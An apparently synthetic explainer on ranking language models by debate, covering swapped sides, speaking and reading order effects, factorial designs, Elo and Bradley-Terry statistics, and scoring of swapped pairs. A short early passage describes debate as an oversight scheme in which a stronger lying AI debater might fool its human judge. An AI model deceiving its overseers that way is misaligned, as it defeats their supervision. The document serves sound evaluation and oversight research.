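# Comparing two language models by debate: swapped sides, permuted orders and how many debates are needed

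## What a debate between two models measures

A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text. Researchers can test which of two models is better by giving both the same exam questions, or by showing people a reply from each and asking which they prefer. In a debate comparison, the two models instead argue opposite sides of a statement, and a judge, usually a third language model but sometimes a person, names the winner. From the wins and losses in many debates, researchers can calculate ratings like those of chess players.

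A single verdict is weak evidence about the two models because it also depends on which side each argued, who spoke last and the judge's habits. Careful comparisons therefore repeat each debate with these conditions swapped and use statistics to test whether any remaining difference could be due to chance.

### One debate from start to finish

The motion is the statement under debate, for example "Cities should ban private cars from their centres". The organiser assigns one model to argue for the motion (PRO) and the other to argue against it (CON). Each model receives written instructions that state its side and the rules. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024), the instructions required the models to back every argument and rebuttal with logic, facts and evidence, and to be convincing, factual and concise.

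The first speaker then opens, and the second answers and adds arguments of its own. Speeches alternate for a fixed number of rounds (four in the experiments of Moniri and colleagues), and before each speech the model receives everything both sides have said so far. The second speaker closes the debate. The judge receives the full transcript, a list of criteria such as clarity, use of evidence, rebuttal and consistency, and an exact format for its answer. It scores both sides and names a winner.

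This is a sequential debate. In a simultaneous debate, both models write their speeches for a round at the same time, and each sees only the earlier rounds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran both kinds, with each debater giving three speeches of about 200 words. An organiser can put either model's text first on the judge's page in a simultaneous debate, but swapping the order in a sequential debate would put replies above the speeches they answer.

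Suppose model A is the better debater, but model B wins the debate about cars. B argued PRO, and perhaps most debaters would find more to say for PRO on this motion, which would give that side an edge called a side advantage. B also spoke last, and used its closing speech to introduce a new figure about shop takings that A had no turn left to challenge. Or the judge may tend to prefer text in a certain position on the page, regardless of content, and B's text was in that position. The effects of speaking last and of position on the page are order effects. The side advantage or either order effect could have decided the verdict, and the transcript doesn't show which did. Moniri and colleagues ran every topic twice, with the roles flipped, because one side may be harder to argue and the judge may favour whoever goes first or last. Two debates on one motion with PRO and CON exchanged are called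 a swapped pair.

### From supervising AI to ranking it

Debate between AI systems began as a proposal for supervising them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training systems whose work people cannot check through a zero-sum game. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as a matter for experiment. In their first test, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could not see the rest. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying program, each committed to its claim in advance, took turns choosing the six pixels, the classifier favoured the honest program's claim on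 88.9% of the images.

When debate is used for supervision, the debaters should be equally strong, since a much stronger liar might get away with lies the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggested using two copies of the same network. When debate is used to compare models, the organiser assigns the sides, nobody needs to know which side is right, and the aim is to measure the difference in strength. An analogy in the 2018 paper suits comparison better than supervision. An amateur Go player who watches two professionals play one game can guess that the winner is stronger without being able to evaluate the moves. But the rules of Go settle who won, whereas only the judge decides who won a debate. Irving and colleagues also saw that the first and second speakers are in different positions. One of their remedies was to hold two debates on each question, with the order swapped, and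 have the human judge the two together.

Moniri and colleagues developed a way to rank models by debate because fixed sets of questions can end up in the training data of later models. Human voting, as in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a platform where people compare the replies of two models, avoids that problem but takes a lot of human time. Moniri and colleagues held 50 debates on 25 topics between each pair of nine models, with GPT-4 as judge, and obtained nearly the same ranking as Chatbot Arena. The distance between the two rankings was 0.083 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed), equivalent to 3 of the 36 pairs of models being in the opposite order.

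*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes a way to turn existing exam questions into debates. One model defends the official answer, the other invents and defends an alternative, and the judge does not know which answer is official. The sides are unequal by design, so a comparison would be nearly worthless unless the models also swapped sides. By 2026, debate was also used as a public benchmark with published ratings.

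### Win rate, Elo gap and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of verdicts that go to a given model. A win rate of 0.5 means the two models are equally persuasive. But the win rate depends on the opponent, so 0.6 against a strong model is a better result than 0.6 against a weak one.

The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each competitor a single strength, from which every win probability follows. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. If the strengths are π_A and π_B, both positive numbers, then

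P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

A model with twice the strength wins two times in three. With π = e^x this becomes 1/(1 + e^(−(x_A − x_B))), so that only the difference between the two values of x matters. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, uses the same curve in different units:

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

The gap is A's rating minus B's, and 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1.

| Elo gap | Probability that the stronger model wins | Odds |
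|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.529 | 1.12 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.571 | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 3.16 to 1 |

The formula can also be inverted to give the rating gap from the win probability p: gap = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)). A model that wins 64 debates and loses 36 is about 100 points ahead. The basic rating model does not cover ties, which are commonly counted as half a win for each side, as in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026). Adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,400 means nothing without the other models' ratings.

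We can use this scale to put figures, again invented, on the debate about cars. Suppose A is 50 points stronger than B, and the easier side, the last word and the better place on the page each add 60 points to the model that has it. On equal terms, A wins 57% of the time. If B has only one of the three advantages, A is effectively 10 points behind and wins 49%. A wins 32% if B has all three advantages, and 79% if A has all three. In this example, the conditions change the result much more than the difference in strength between the models does.

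### Significance, power and the minimum detectable difference

Even with every condition exchanged, verdicts contain luck. How much a record of wins can prove is easiest to see with a coin.

Someone tosses a coin 100 times to test whether it is biased, and decides beforehand to call it biased if it shows 61 or more heads, or 39 or fewer. A fair coin will be wrongly called biased in 3.5% of such experiments. The significance level is the highest rate of these false alarms that the experimenter will accept, by convention usually 5%. Cutoffs of 60 and 40 would exceed that level, because a fair coin reaches one of them 5.7% of the time. The p-value of a result is the probability that a fair coin gives a result at least that far from 50, so the p-value of exactly 60 heads is the same 5.7%, or 0.057.

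A test can also miss a bias that exists. Its power is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size. If a coin lands heads 64% of the time, the equivalent of a 100-point Elo gap, 100 tosses give a significant result in about 77% of experiments, a power of 0.77. The power is about 0.25 for the equivalent of a 50-point gap and about 0.07 for a 20-point gap, barely more than the false-alarm rate. So if 100 tosses show no significant bias, a large bias is unlikely but a moderate one is still quite possible.

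The minimum detectable difference is the smallest difference that the test would detect with a chosen power, often 0.8. It comes from the same calculation in reverse. With 100 tosses, it corresponds to a coin that lands heads 64.5% of the time, or a gap of about 104 points. With 400 tosses, it falls to 57.2%, or about 50 points, so four times as many tosses halve the difference that the test can detect.

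Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied these ideas to comparisons of language models on the same questions, under the name "minimum detectable effect". In Miller's worked example, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5% on the same set of questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against expecting the same reduction in general, since it depends on how much the answers vary. Debates also differ from coin tosses because two debates on the same motion share its side advantage and subject matter, so they are not independent.

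### Three meanings of "permutation"

Accounts of such comparisons use "permutation" for three different operations, so a phrase like "we used 100 permutations" is unclear unless the writer specifies which one.

As part of the design, permuting means changing who argues which side, who speaks first or whose text the judge reads first. This requires new debates, or at least new verdicts on existing ones, which cost money. Of the three operations, only this one counters side advantage and order effects.

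In a significance test, permuting means exchanging the names of the two models in existing results. If the models are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is called A. A program therefore exchanges the names at random within each motion and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which one model leads the other by at least as much as in the real results. Statisticians call this a sign-flip permutation test because exchanging the names turns a lead of A over B into an equal lead of B over A.

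The traditional Elo method updates ratings one match at a time. After each match, a model's new rating is R + K(S − E), where R is its old rating, S is the result (1 or 0), E is the win probability predicted from the ratings, and K is a constant that sets the step size. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1,400 with K = 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, A ends at about 1,398.5 and B at 1,401.5. If B wins first, the ratings are reversed.

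In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled the same outcomes up to 10,000 times to measure how much match order affects Elo ratings. When the true win probability was close to 0.5, ratings from a single sequence were unstable and could put the weaker model on top. Averages over at least 100 reshuffles were much steadier. Dependence on order is useful in chess because players improve and decline, so recent games are better evidence of their current strength, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids the problem by using all results at once, and Chatbot Arena switched to it from Elo. Neither reshuffling nor a Bradley-Terry fit corrects bias in the verdicts, such as the second speaker winning too often, because both methods use the same verdicts.

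### What the comparison estimates

For a given judge and a given set of motions, a comparison with exchanged sides estimates this quantity:

θ = the average over the motions of ½ × [P(A wins as PRO) + P(A wins as CON)].

Each probability is an average over the speaking and reading orders in the design. θ is the rate at which A persuades that judge on those motions. It can change when the judge or the motions change, even if both models stay the same.

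Lopsided motions make two models look more alike than they are, even when the sides are swapped perfectly. Suppose again that one model is 50 points stronger than the other, and that one side of each motion is worth 300 points. The stronger model wins 88% of its debates on the easy side and 19% on the hard side. Its overall win rate is 53.7%, which converts back to a gap of 26 points.

Moniri and colleagues concede that a weak judge picks the model that is better at convincing it, which may not be the model with the more factual case. They add that human voters have the same failing, and that people look for persuasiveness in an everyday chatbot. Their results held up fairly well under other judges. When Llama-3-70b replaced GPT-4 as the judge of one model's debates against eight opponents, the winner changed in one of the eight pairings. Three student volunteers each judged 50 debates between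 two of the models, and agreed with GPT-4 in 43, 41 and 38 of them.

Agreement between judges does not show that they are responding to the substance of the arguments. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts before human raters and won 51.2% of the time. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence and originality. Carro and colleagues found a clearer gap between winning and argument quality in 2025. Models won more debates when they argued for positions they already held, but in direct comparisons another judge model rated their arguments for the opposite positions as better.

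When a question has a correct answer, one can check whether persuasion leads the judge towards it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% and that of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068). Winning a debate therefore shows that a model can persuade a particular judge, but whether it persuaded the judge of the correct answer has to be measured separately.

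## Choosing what to swap: sides, speaking order and the order the judge reads

An organiser can swap four things between two models: the side each one argues, who opens the debate, whose text the judge reads first, and the names the debaters appear under. Swapping the sides or the opener requires a new debate, because the models would write different speeches. To swap the reading order or the names, the organiser can usually just show the judge an existing debate again with that change made.

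### The eight combinations

Side, opener and reading order each have two settings, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Statisticians call this a factorial design, and each combination a cell.

| Cell | Argues PRO | Opens | Judge reads first | What the cell requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | new debate |
| 2 | A | A | B | second judgment of the debate in cell 1 |
| 3 | A | B | B | new debate |
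| 4 | A | B | A | second judgment of the debate in cell 3 |
| 5 | B | A | A | new debate |
| 6 | B | A | B | second judgment of the debate in cell 5 |
| 7 | B | B | B | new debate |
| 8 | B | B | A | second judgment of the debate in cell 7 |

Filling the whole table takes four debates and eight judgments. The opener and the reading order must be able to vary separately, as they can when "reads first" means the side that the final question to the judge mentions first. In an ordinary transcript, the judge reads the opener first, so only four distinct cells remain.

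In a sequential debate, a judge who reads the speeches in the order they were given always starts with the opener. That leaves cells 1, 3, 5 and 7, each of which needs its own debate, so a full set for one motion takes four debates and four judgments. In a simultaneous debate nobody opens, so the "Opens" column doesn't apply and the eight cells merge into four. A full set then takes two debates, one for each assignment of sides, and four judgments, because each debate is read in both orders.

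### Why a new opener means a new debate

Suppose each model gives three speeches. In a sequential debate, the opener writes its speeches after reading none, one and two of its opponent's. The second speaker writes its speeches after reading one, two and three, so it has one more opportunity to attack, and the opener can't answer its last speech. Carro and colleagues regarded this as an unjustified advantage. In a simultaneous debate, both models write after reading none, one and two of the other's speeches, and neither can answer the other's closing speech.

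The model that speaks first may also have an advantage, because everything said afterwards responds to it. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) measured this in teams of one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. Each team discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then chose an answer by majority vote. Ten such teams answered 798 questions twice, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last. Where the strong and weak models had disagreed before the discussion and the team chose one of their two answers, it chose the strong model's 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last.

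No outside judge decided those discussions, and the models were free to change their minds, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge treats the model that speaks first. It does show that changing the speaking order changes what the models go on to write, an effect that rearranging an old transcript cannot reproduce.

The effect of who speaks first can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes in the early rounds if the Republican had spoken first, and more left-leaning ones if the Democrat had. By the concluding remarks, the difference had mostly disappeared. The experimenters then fixed the order, with the neutral agent first and the Democrat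 last. This is reasonable for tracking attitudes, but in a judged debate it would give the Democrat the last word every time.

### Names

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, showed that changing only the labels for the two sides can change a judge's verdicts. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge written debates between people on debate.org. To test for bias, they sampled 1,300 debates in which PRO and CON won the audience vote equally often and spoke last equally often. GPT-3.5 gave CON 53% of its verdicts when PRO was labelled A and CON was labelled B, and 76% when the labels were 1 and −1.

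GPT-3.5 also favoured whichever label came second in the final question. It still leaned towards PRO after the researchers shuffled the labels and their positions, and only having the two models swap sides can balance that preference.

A judge's bias toward a letter is easy to confuse with a bias toward a position. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that language-model judges tended to choose A over B even after the arguments had swapped places. If A is always the first option, such a result could come from the letter or from the position.

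A simple solution is to tie the names to the sides. PRO might be "Red" and CON "Blue" in every debate on one motion, so the models swap names whenever they swap sides. On the next motion, PRO is "Blue" and CON "Red". Names should never reveal which model is speaking. If an organiser changes the names in a finished debate, they also have to change them inside the speeches, because debaters often address each other by name.

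### When PRO always opens

Many debates have a fixed rule that PRO speaks first. One exchange of sides then exchanges the speaking order too. This keeps the comparison between the models fair but mixes up the two effects, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over many motions A wins these shares of its debates:

| | A opens | A speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| A argues PRO | 52% | 68% |
| A argues CON | 44% | 60% |

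A's average is 56%. Arguing PRO adds 8 percentage points for A (52 against 44, or 68 against 60), and speaking second adds 16. If PRO always opens, the organiser sees only the 52% and the 60%. Their average is still 56%, so the comparison of the models is correct. But A does 8 points worse as PRO because CON always speaks second, and the organiser would wrongly conclude that CON is the easier side.

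In symbols, let S be +1 if A argues PRO and −1 if B does, and let O be +1 if A opens and −1 if B does. If the effects simply add up, then

A's win rate = ½ + d + s × S + o × O,

where d is A's lead over an even score, s the effect of arguing PRO and o the effect of opening. In the example d is 6 points, s is 4 and o is −8. When PRO always opens, S and O are equal in every debate, so the two win rates are ½ + d + (s + o) and ½ + d − (s + o). Their average gives ½ + d. Half their difference gives s + o, and no number of further debates under the same rule will separate the two.

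This may not matter for a ranking, but it does if the organiser wants to know whether to rewrite lopsided motions or change the format. The result also holds only for debates that PRO opens. If A were unusually good at opening for PRO and closing for CON, its lead would shrink in debates that CON opens.

The organiser can measure both effects without running extra debates. PRO opens both debates on each motion in a randomly chosen half, and CON opens both debates on each of the other motions. Half the difference between A's win rates as PRO and as CON is then s + o for the first group of motions and s − o for the second. The average of these two results is s, and half their difference is o.

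### Full crossing, half of the cells or random assignment

Full crossing means running every cell on every motion. It separates all the effects and also reveals whether they depend on one another. Designs with fewer cells give up some of this information:

| Cells on each motion | Debates | Judgments | What the organiser can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 4 | 8 | side, opener and reading order |
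| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 4 | side from order, but not opener from reading order |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2 | 4 | reading order from the rest, but not side from opener |
| 1, 7 | 2 | 2 | none of the effects |

All four designs compare the models fairly because they consist of mirror pairs. Two cells are a mirror pair if A and B trade every condition between them. The pairs are 1 and 7, 2 and 8, 3 and 5, and 4 and 6. If the models are identical, A's chance of winning in one cell equals B's chance in its mirror image, so each model scores exactly 50% on average, however large the advantages of side and order are.

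The usual textbook way to halve a factorial design lacks this property. It selects cells 1, 3, 6 and 8, where each condition favours A twice and B twice and every combination of two conditions occurs once. Suppose two identical models debate, and PRO, the opening and the first place on the page are each worth 200 Elo points. In cell 1, A has all three advantages and wins 97% of the time. In each of the other three cells, A has one advantage and B has two, so A wins 24% of the time. A's average is 42%, when it should be 50%. With advantages of 60 points the error is only half a percentage point, but nobody knows the size of the advantages beforehand. An organiser who uses this half should also run the other half (cells 2, 4, 5 and 7) on an equal number of motions.

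The simplest alternative is random assignment, in which a program tosses a coin for every condition in each debate. The assignments even out over many repetitions of the experiment, but a single experiment can be lopsided. In 100 debates, A might well argue PRO 60 times. If arguing PRO is worth 60 Elo points, two equal models would then be expected to score 51.7% and 48.3%, which looks like a gap of 12 Elo points. Mirror pairs rule out this imbalance and also make the comparison more precise.

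Coin tosses are still useful for secondary choices, such as which motions PRO speaks first on or what the debaters are called. The program should store the seed, the number that starts its random sequence, so that others can reproduce the assignment. In their 2026 experiments with panels of judges, Carro and colleagues derived each debate's seed from its identifier.

### Whom the order favours

An organiser cannot correct for order effects by making the same adjustment every time, because in the measurements so far the effects have not always run in the same direction.

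In Liu and colleagues' balanced sample (2024), the side that spoke last did better. With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 gave PRO 61% of its verdicts when PRO spoke last and 33% when CON did. The audience had split evenly in both groups of debates, so the difference probably comes from the judge. GPT-4 also tended to favour the closing side, though both models are now old.

People in a more recent experiment tended to side with the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate of six speeches and chose a side. The correct side was chosen by 63% of participants when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider, 75% against 32%,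 among the 72 participants who read debates without the rhetorical tricks the study was designed to test.

Another possible explanation is that the correct side, which accused the culprit, happened to open in the easier stories. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the correct side opened in two and spoke second in the other two. Among the 242 participants whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy ranged from 29% in one story to 72% in another. There are six ways to choose two stories out of four, so a random draw would pick the easiest two one time in six. The reported significance (p < 0.001) accounts for chance differences between participants but not between stories. Running every story in both orders would have separated the two explanations.

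The evidence on reading order is cleaner, because the judge can read the same simultaneous debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this in 2026 with their science and technology debates. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was 83.3% accurate when the correct argument came first in each round and 42.4% accurate when it came second. The even smaller Gemma-3-4B was 67.7% and 27.3% accurate, respectively.

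In further tests, the researchers included a true or a false general belief about the topic in the judges' instructions. All three small models, including Qwen2.5-7B, were again more accurate with the correct argument first. With a true belief, Qwen's accuracy was 86.2% in that order and 58.3% in the other. The order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model. Its accuracy in the two orders was 90.9% and 96.0% with a true belief, and 7.1% and 9.1% with a false one.

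The choice of order would have changed the conclusion about whether debate helps these judges. When Llama's instructions included a true belief, its accuracy rose from 81.0% before the debate to 86.5% after it if the correct argument came first, but fell to 53.5% if the correct argument came second.

Order mattered least in a task with fairly clear answers. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used debate to decide whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. Two copies of Llama-3.3-70B started from opposite positions, "relevant" and "not relevant", and could revise them over two rounds. If they agreed, their answer became the label. Otherwise, a person decided.

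The researchers then swapped the starting positions. Of 676 labels, 654 (96.7%) stayed the same. Eight changed from relevant to not relevant when "not relevant" came first, and 14 changed the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. But these debaters had to agree with each other and had no judge to persuade. In each round they also responded only to the previous round, so neither had the last word. The result is reassuring for labelling, but an organiser shouldn't expect the same stability from contests over disputed motions.

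The published figures are easier to compare as the share of decisions that went to whoever spoke or appeared first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first argument won 83.3% of the time when it was correct and 57.6% (100 − 42.4) when it was wrong, an average of 70%.

| Who decided | Format | Share for the first position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | sequential, human debaters | 36% | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
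| 369 people | sequential | 61% | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | simultaneous | 70% | Carro and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemma-3-4B | simultaneous | 70% | Carro and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with beliefs in its instructions | simultaneous | 48% | Carro and colleagues, 2026 |
| The debaters, by agreement | simultaneous, starting positions exchanged | 50% | Ban and colleagues |
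| The debaters, by majority vote | sequential | 61% of disagreements | Xu and colleagues |

The direction of the order bias depends on the judge and the format, and it might differ between motions even with the same judge. Balancing the order avoids having to predict the direction.

### Checking that the swap took place

The largest comparison of the two formats also shows how a planned swap can fail. In 2025, Carro and colleagues had GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The four models form six pairings, and each pairing debated every question twice in each format. In the simultaneous format, the models exchanged sides for the second debate and the judge read each debate in both orders, which gave 24 judgments per question. In the sequential format, a different debater opened each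 time and the judge read each debate once, which gave 12.

Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win at least 163 or at most 127 only about 4% of the time. The second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings, all except GPT-o3 against Gemini.

But in these debates the opener chose its side, and the second speaker had to take the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its view, and models often switched sides to please this judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the verdicts, and it was instructed to be objective rather than to play the judge described. An opener could therefore defend a position it had adopted for a judge who didn't decide the debate, while its opponent defended the position the opener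 had originally preferred.

That could be a handicap. On average, 85.9% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts on a question favored the same position, regardless of which debater defended it, and models were more persuasive when they argued for their own views. Part of the apparent advantage of speaking second may therefore come from the side the second speaker defended.

Letting the models choose also meant that the second debate did not always exchange the sides. Suppose the question is whether to report a colleague:

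| Choices | First debate | Second debate | Sides exchanged? | Opener exchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer "yes" | A opens for "yes", B argues "no" | B opens for "yes", A argues "no" | yes | yes |
| A prefers "yes", B prefers "no" | A opens for "yes", B argues "no" | B opens for "no", A argues "yes" | no | yes |

If both models prefer "yes", they swap sides between the two debates, but the opener argues "yes" both times, so the effect of side can't be separated from the effect of speaking order. If A prefers "yes" and B prefers "no", A argues "yes" in both debates. If A wins both, the result counts as a sweep, although "yes" may simply have been the easier answer to defend. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some reruns repeated the same assignment, but in their statistical appendix they treat every model as having argued both sides.

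The records are still useful if one sorts the questions by whether the two models made the same choice. When they chose differently, each answer came once from the opener and once from the second speaker, so those questions give a fair measure of the order effect. When they made the same choice, the models swapped both side and order, so those questions give a fair comparison of the models.

The sequential ratings also need some caution because the exchange of sides was incomplete. Gemini was slightly ahead of GPT-4o in the sequential format (−54 against −60 Elo points) but well behind in the simultaneous one (−88 against −35). This may be because the formats suit the two models differently, or because the incomplete exchange distorted the sequential ratings. GPT-o3 led in both formats, with 108 and 111 points.

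An organiser can catch this kind of error before looking at any verdict. For every judgment, the log should record the motion, which model argued each side, which model spoke first, whose text came first on the page, and the names. A program then keeps one column for each condition (arguing PRO, speaking first, appearing first on the page), enters +1 if A has it and −1 if B has it, and adds up each column within each motion.

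A total of zero means that each model had that condition equally often. In the second row of the table above, the "yes" side column adds up to 2 because a swap is missing. The program should also multiply the side and opener columns and add up the products. If both columns add up to zero, a product total of zero means that the motion can separate the effect of side from the effect of speaking order. The motion in the first row can't separate them because its product total is 2.

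The log records only what the organiser intended, so somebody should also read a sample of transcripts to check that each model argued its assigned side. When the judge reads a simultaneous debate in both orders, a program can compare the two prompts. They should contain the same speeches, word for word, with the two debaters' texts swapped within every round.

### A schedule for one motion

A full sequential schedule for the motion "Cities should ban private cars from their centres" has four debates. PRO appears as "Red" and CON as "Blue" in all four.

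| Debate | PRO (Red) | CON (Blue) | Opens | Side | Opener | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | B | A | B | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | A | B | B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | B | A | A | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The last three columns each add up to zero. The judge reads every transcript once, in the order of speaking. If the budget allows only two debates per motion, the organiser runs debates 1 and 2 on a random half of the motions and debates 3 and 4 on the rest. Debates 1 and 3 would be a poor pair for a single motion, because A argues PRO in both.

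In the simultaneous format, two debates are enough for four judgments:

| Judgment | Debate | PRO (Red) | CON (Blue) | First on the page in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | A | B | A |
| 2 | first, read again | A | B | B |
| 3 | second | B | A | B |
| 4 | second, read again | B | A | A |

Each judgment takes place in a new conversation, so the judge cannot see its earlier verdict. On the next motion, PRO becomes "Blue" and CON becomes "Red".

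## Scoring a swapped pair, and what pairing gains

Suppose models A and B hold a swapped pair of debates on each of 100 motions. A wins both debates on 22 motions, B wins both on 7, and the other 71 pairs split. An organiser could correctly report A's result as 76%, its share of the 29 pairs that one model won outright, or as 57.5%, which counts every split as half a win.

### What each scoring rule keeps and discards

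The strictest rule counts only sweeps, in which one model wins from both sides of a motion and so can't owe its success to the easier side. Carro and colleagues used this rule for their significance tests in 2025, removing ties and testing whether the remaining results differed from 50-50. But the rule ignores the number of splits, so 22 sweeps against 7 look the same after 29 motions as after 1,000. Anyone who uses it should state how many pairs split.

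Counting a split as half a win keeps that information. The experimenters in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), who had models defend opposite answers to reading-comprehension questions, did the equivalent: they calculated a model's win rate under each assignment of answers and averaged the two. If A sweeps a motions and B sweeps b out of n, then

A's average pair score = ½ + (a − b)/(2n).

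Splits don't change a − b, but they increase n, which moves the score closer to one half. The score estimates θ, the rate at which A persuades this judge on these motions.

When the judge reads each simultaneous debate in both orders, a swapped pair has four verdicts. Their average is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Carro and colleagues calculated their simultaneous Elo ratings from these scores. A debate whose winner changes with the reading order counts as half a win, so the score shows how firm the result was, but not why. For example, a score of 0.5 can arise in six ways. In two of them, the same side of the motion won all four verdicts. In two others, the text in the same position on the page won all four. Neither side nor position explains the verdicts in the remaining two. A lopsided motion should be replaced, while a position effect may require a different judge, so the log should keep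 the four verdicts as well as their average.

Chess programmers sometimes use a coarser rule. Pohl's *Anti Draw Openings* supplies a tool that converts any lead within a pair of games into a full win. In a debate comparison, this rule would turn a score of 0.75 into 1, hiding the fact that one of the four verdicts went the other way.

If the judge awards points, the organiser can average the margins instead. Suppose A gets 8 points to B's 6 in one debate, and 6 to B's 7 in the other. Each model wins once, but A leads by an average of half a point. If the easier side always adds the same number of points, that advantage raises A's margin in one debate and lowers it equally in the other, so it cancels out in the average.

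Using margins requires more trust in the points. A two-point lead has to mean the same on every motion, and one extreme score can outweigh several close debates. With several judges, one who uses the whole scale influences the average more than one who gives only sevens and eights. If a judge scores every debate 8 to 7, the margins add no information beyond who won.

A published figure is hard to interpret without the scoring rule. In the simultaneous format, Carro and colleagues had 870 swapped pairs (six pairings of models on 145 questions) and reported 185 decisive trials. If those were all the pairs with a score other than 0.5, the stronger models' average score could be at most ½ + 185/(2 × 870), or 60.6%. Yet the published win rates of the stronger models average 64%. Perhaps the win rates leave out splits, or the tests treated scores such as 0.75 as ties, or the 185 trials come from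 only some of the pairs. The size of the stronger models' lead depends on which explanation is right.

### Why side advantage does not bias the sweeps

A simple model shows how 76% and 57.5% can describe the same two debaters. Let d be A's strength minus B's, and let g be the side advantage, both measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of winning). One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points. A's log-odds of winning are d + g when it argues the easier side and d − g when it argues the harder side, so its odds are e^(d+g) and e^(d−g).

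Assume also that the two debates are independent given the motion. In other words, once we know how lopsided the motion is, the winner of the first debate tells us nothing more about the second. If A wins the two debates with probabilities P₁ and P₂, it sweeps with probability P₁P₂, and B sweeps with probability (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂). Dividing the first by the second gives

odds of an A sweep against a B sweep = P₁/(1 − P₁) × P₂/(1 − P₂) = e^(d+g) × e^(d−g) = e^(2d).

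The side advantage cancels, whatever its size. The table shows this, in rounded percentages, for a model 100 Elo points stronger than its opponent.

| Side advantage (Elo) | A sweeps | B sweeps | Splits | A's share of sweeps | A's average pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 13% | 46% | 76% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 38% | 12% | 50% | 76% | 63.0% |
| 200 | 31% | 10% | 60% | 76% | 60.4% |
| 300 | 22% | 7% | 71% | 76% | 57.5% |

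The last row is the example at the start of this section. As motions become more lopsided, sweeps turn into splits. This pulls the average pair score towards 50%, but A's and B's sweeps fall by the same proportion.

To convert sweeps into an Elo gap, use

gap = 200 × log10(A's sweeps / B's sweeps).

With 22 sweeps against 7, the gap is about 100 points. The factor is 200 instead of the usual 400 because a sweep takes two wins. The ordinary Elo formula would give about 200 points for 76%, twice the true gap, and about 53 points for 57.5%, roughly half of it.

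The cancellation works even when some motions are more lopsided than others, because the ratio is e^(2d) on each motion and therefore also in the total. It also works when A is better at one side than the other. If A's lead is d₁ on one side and d₂ on the other, the ratio is e^(d₁+d₂). The conversion is less exact when A is much stronger on some subjects than on others, because the total then mixes different ratios.

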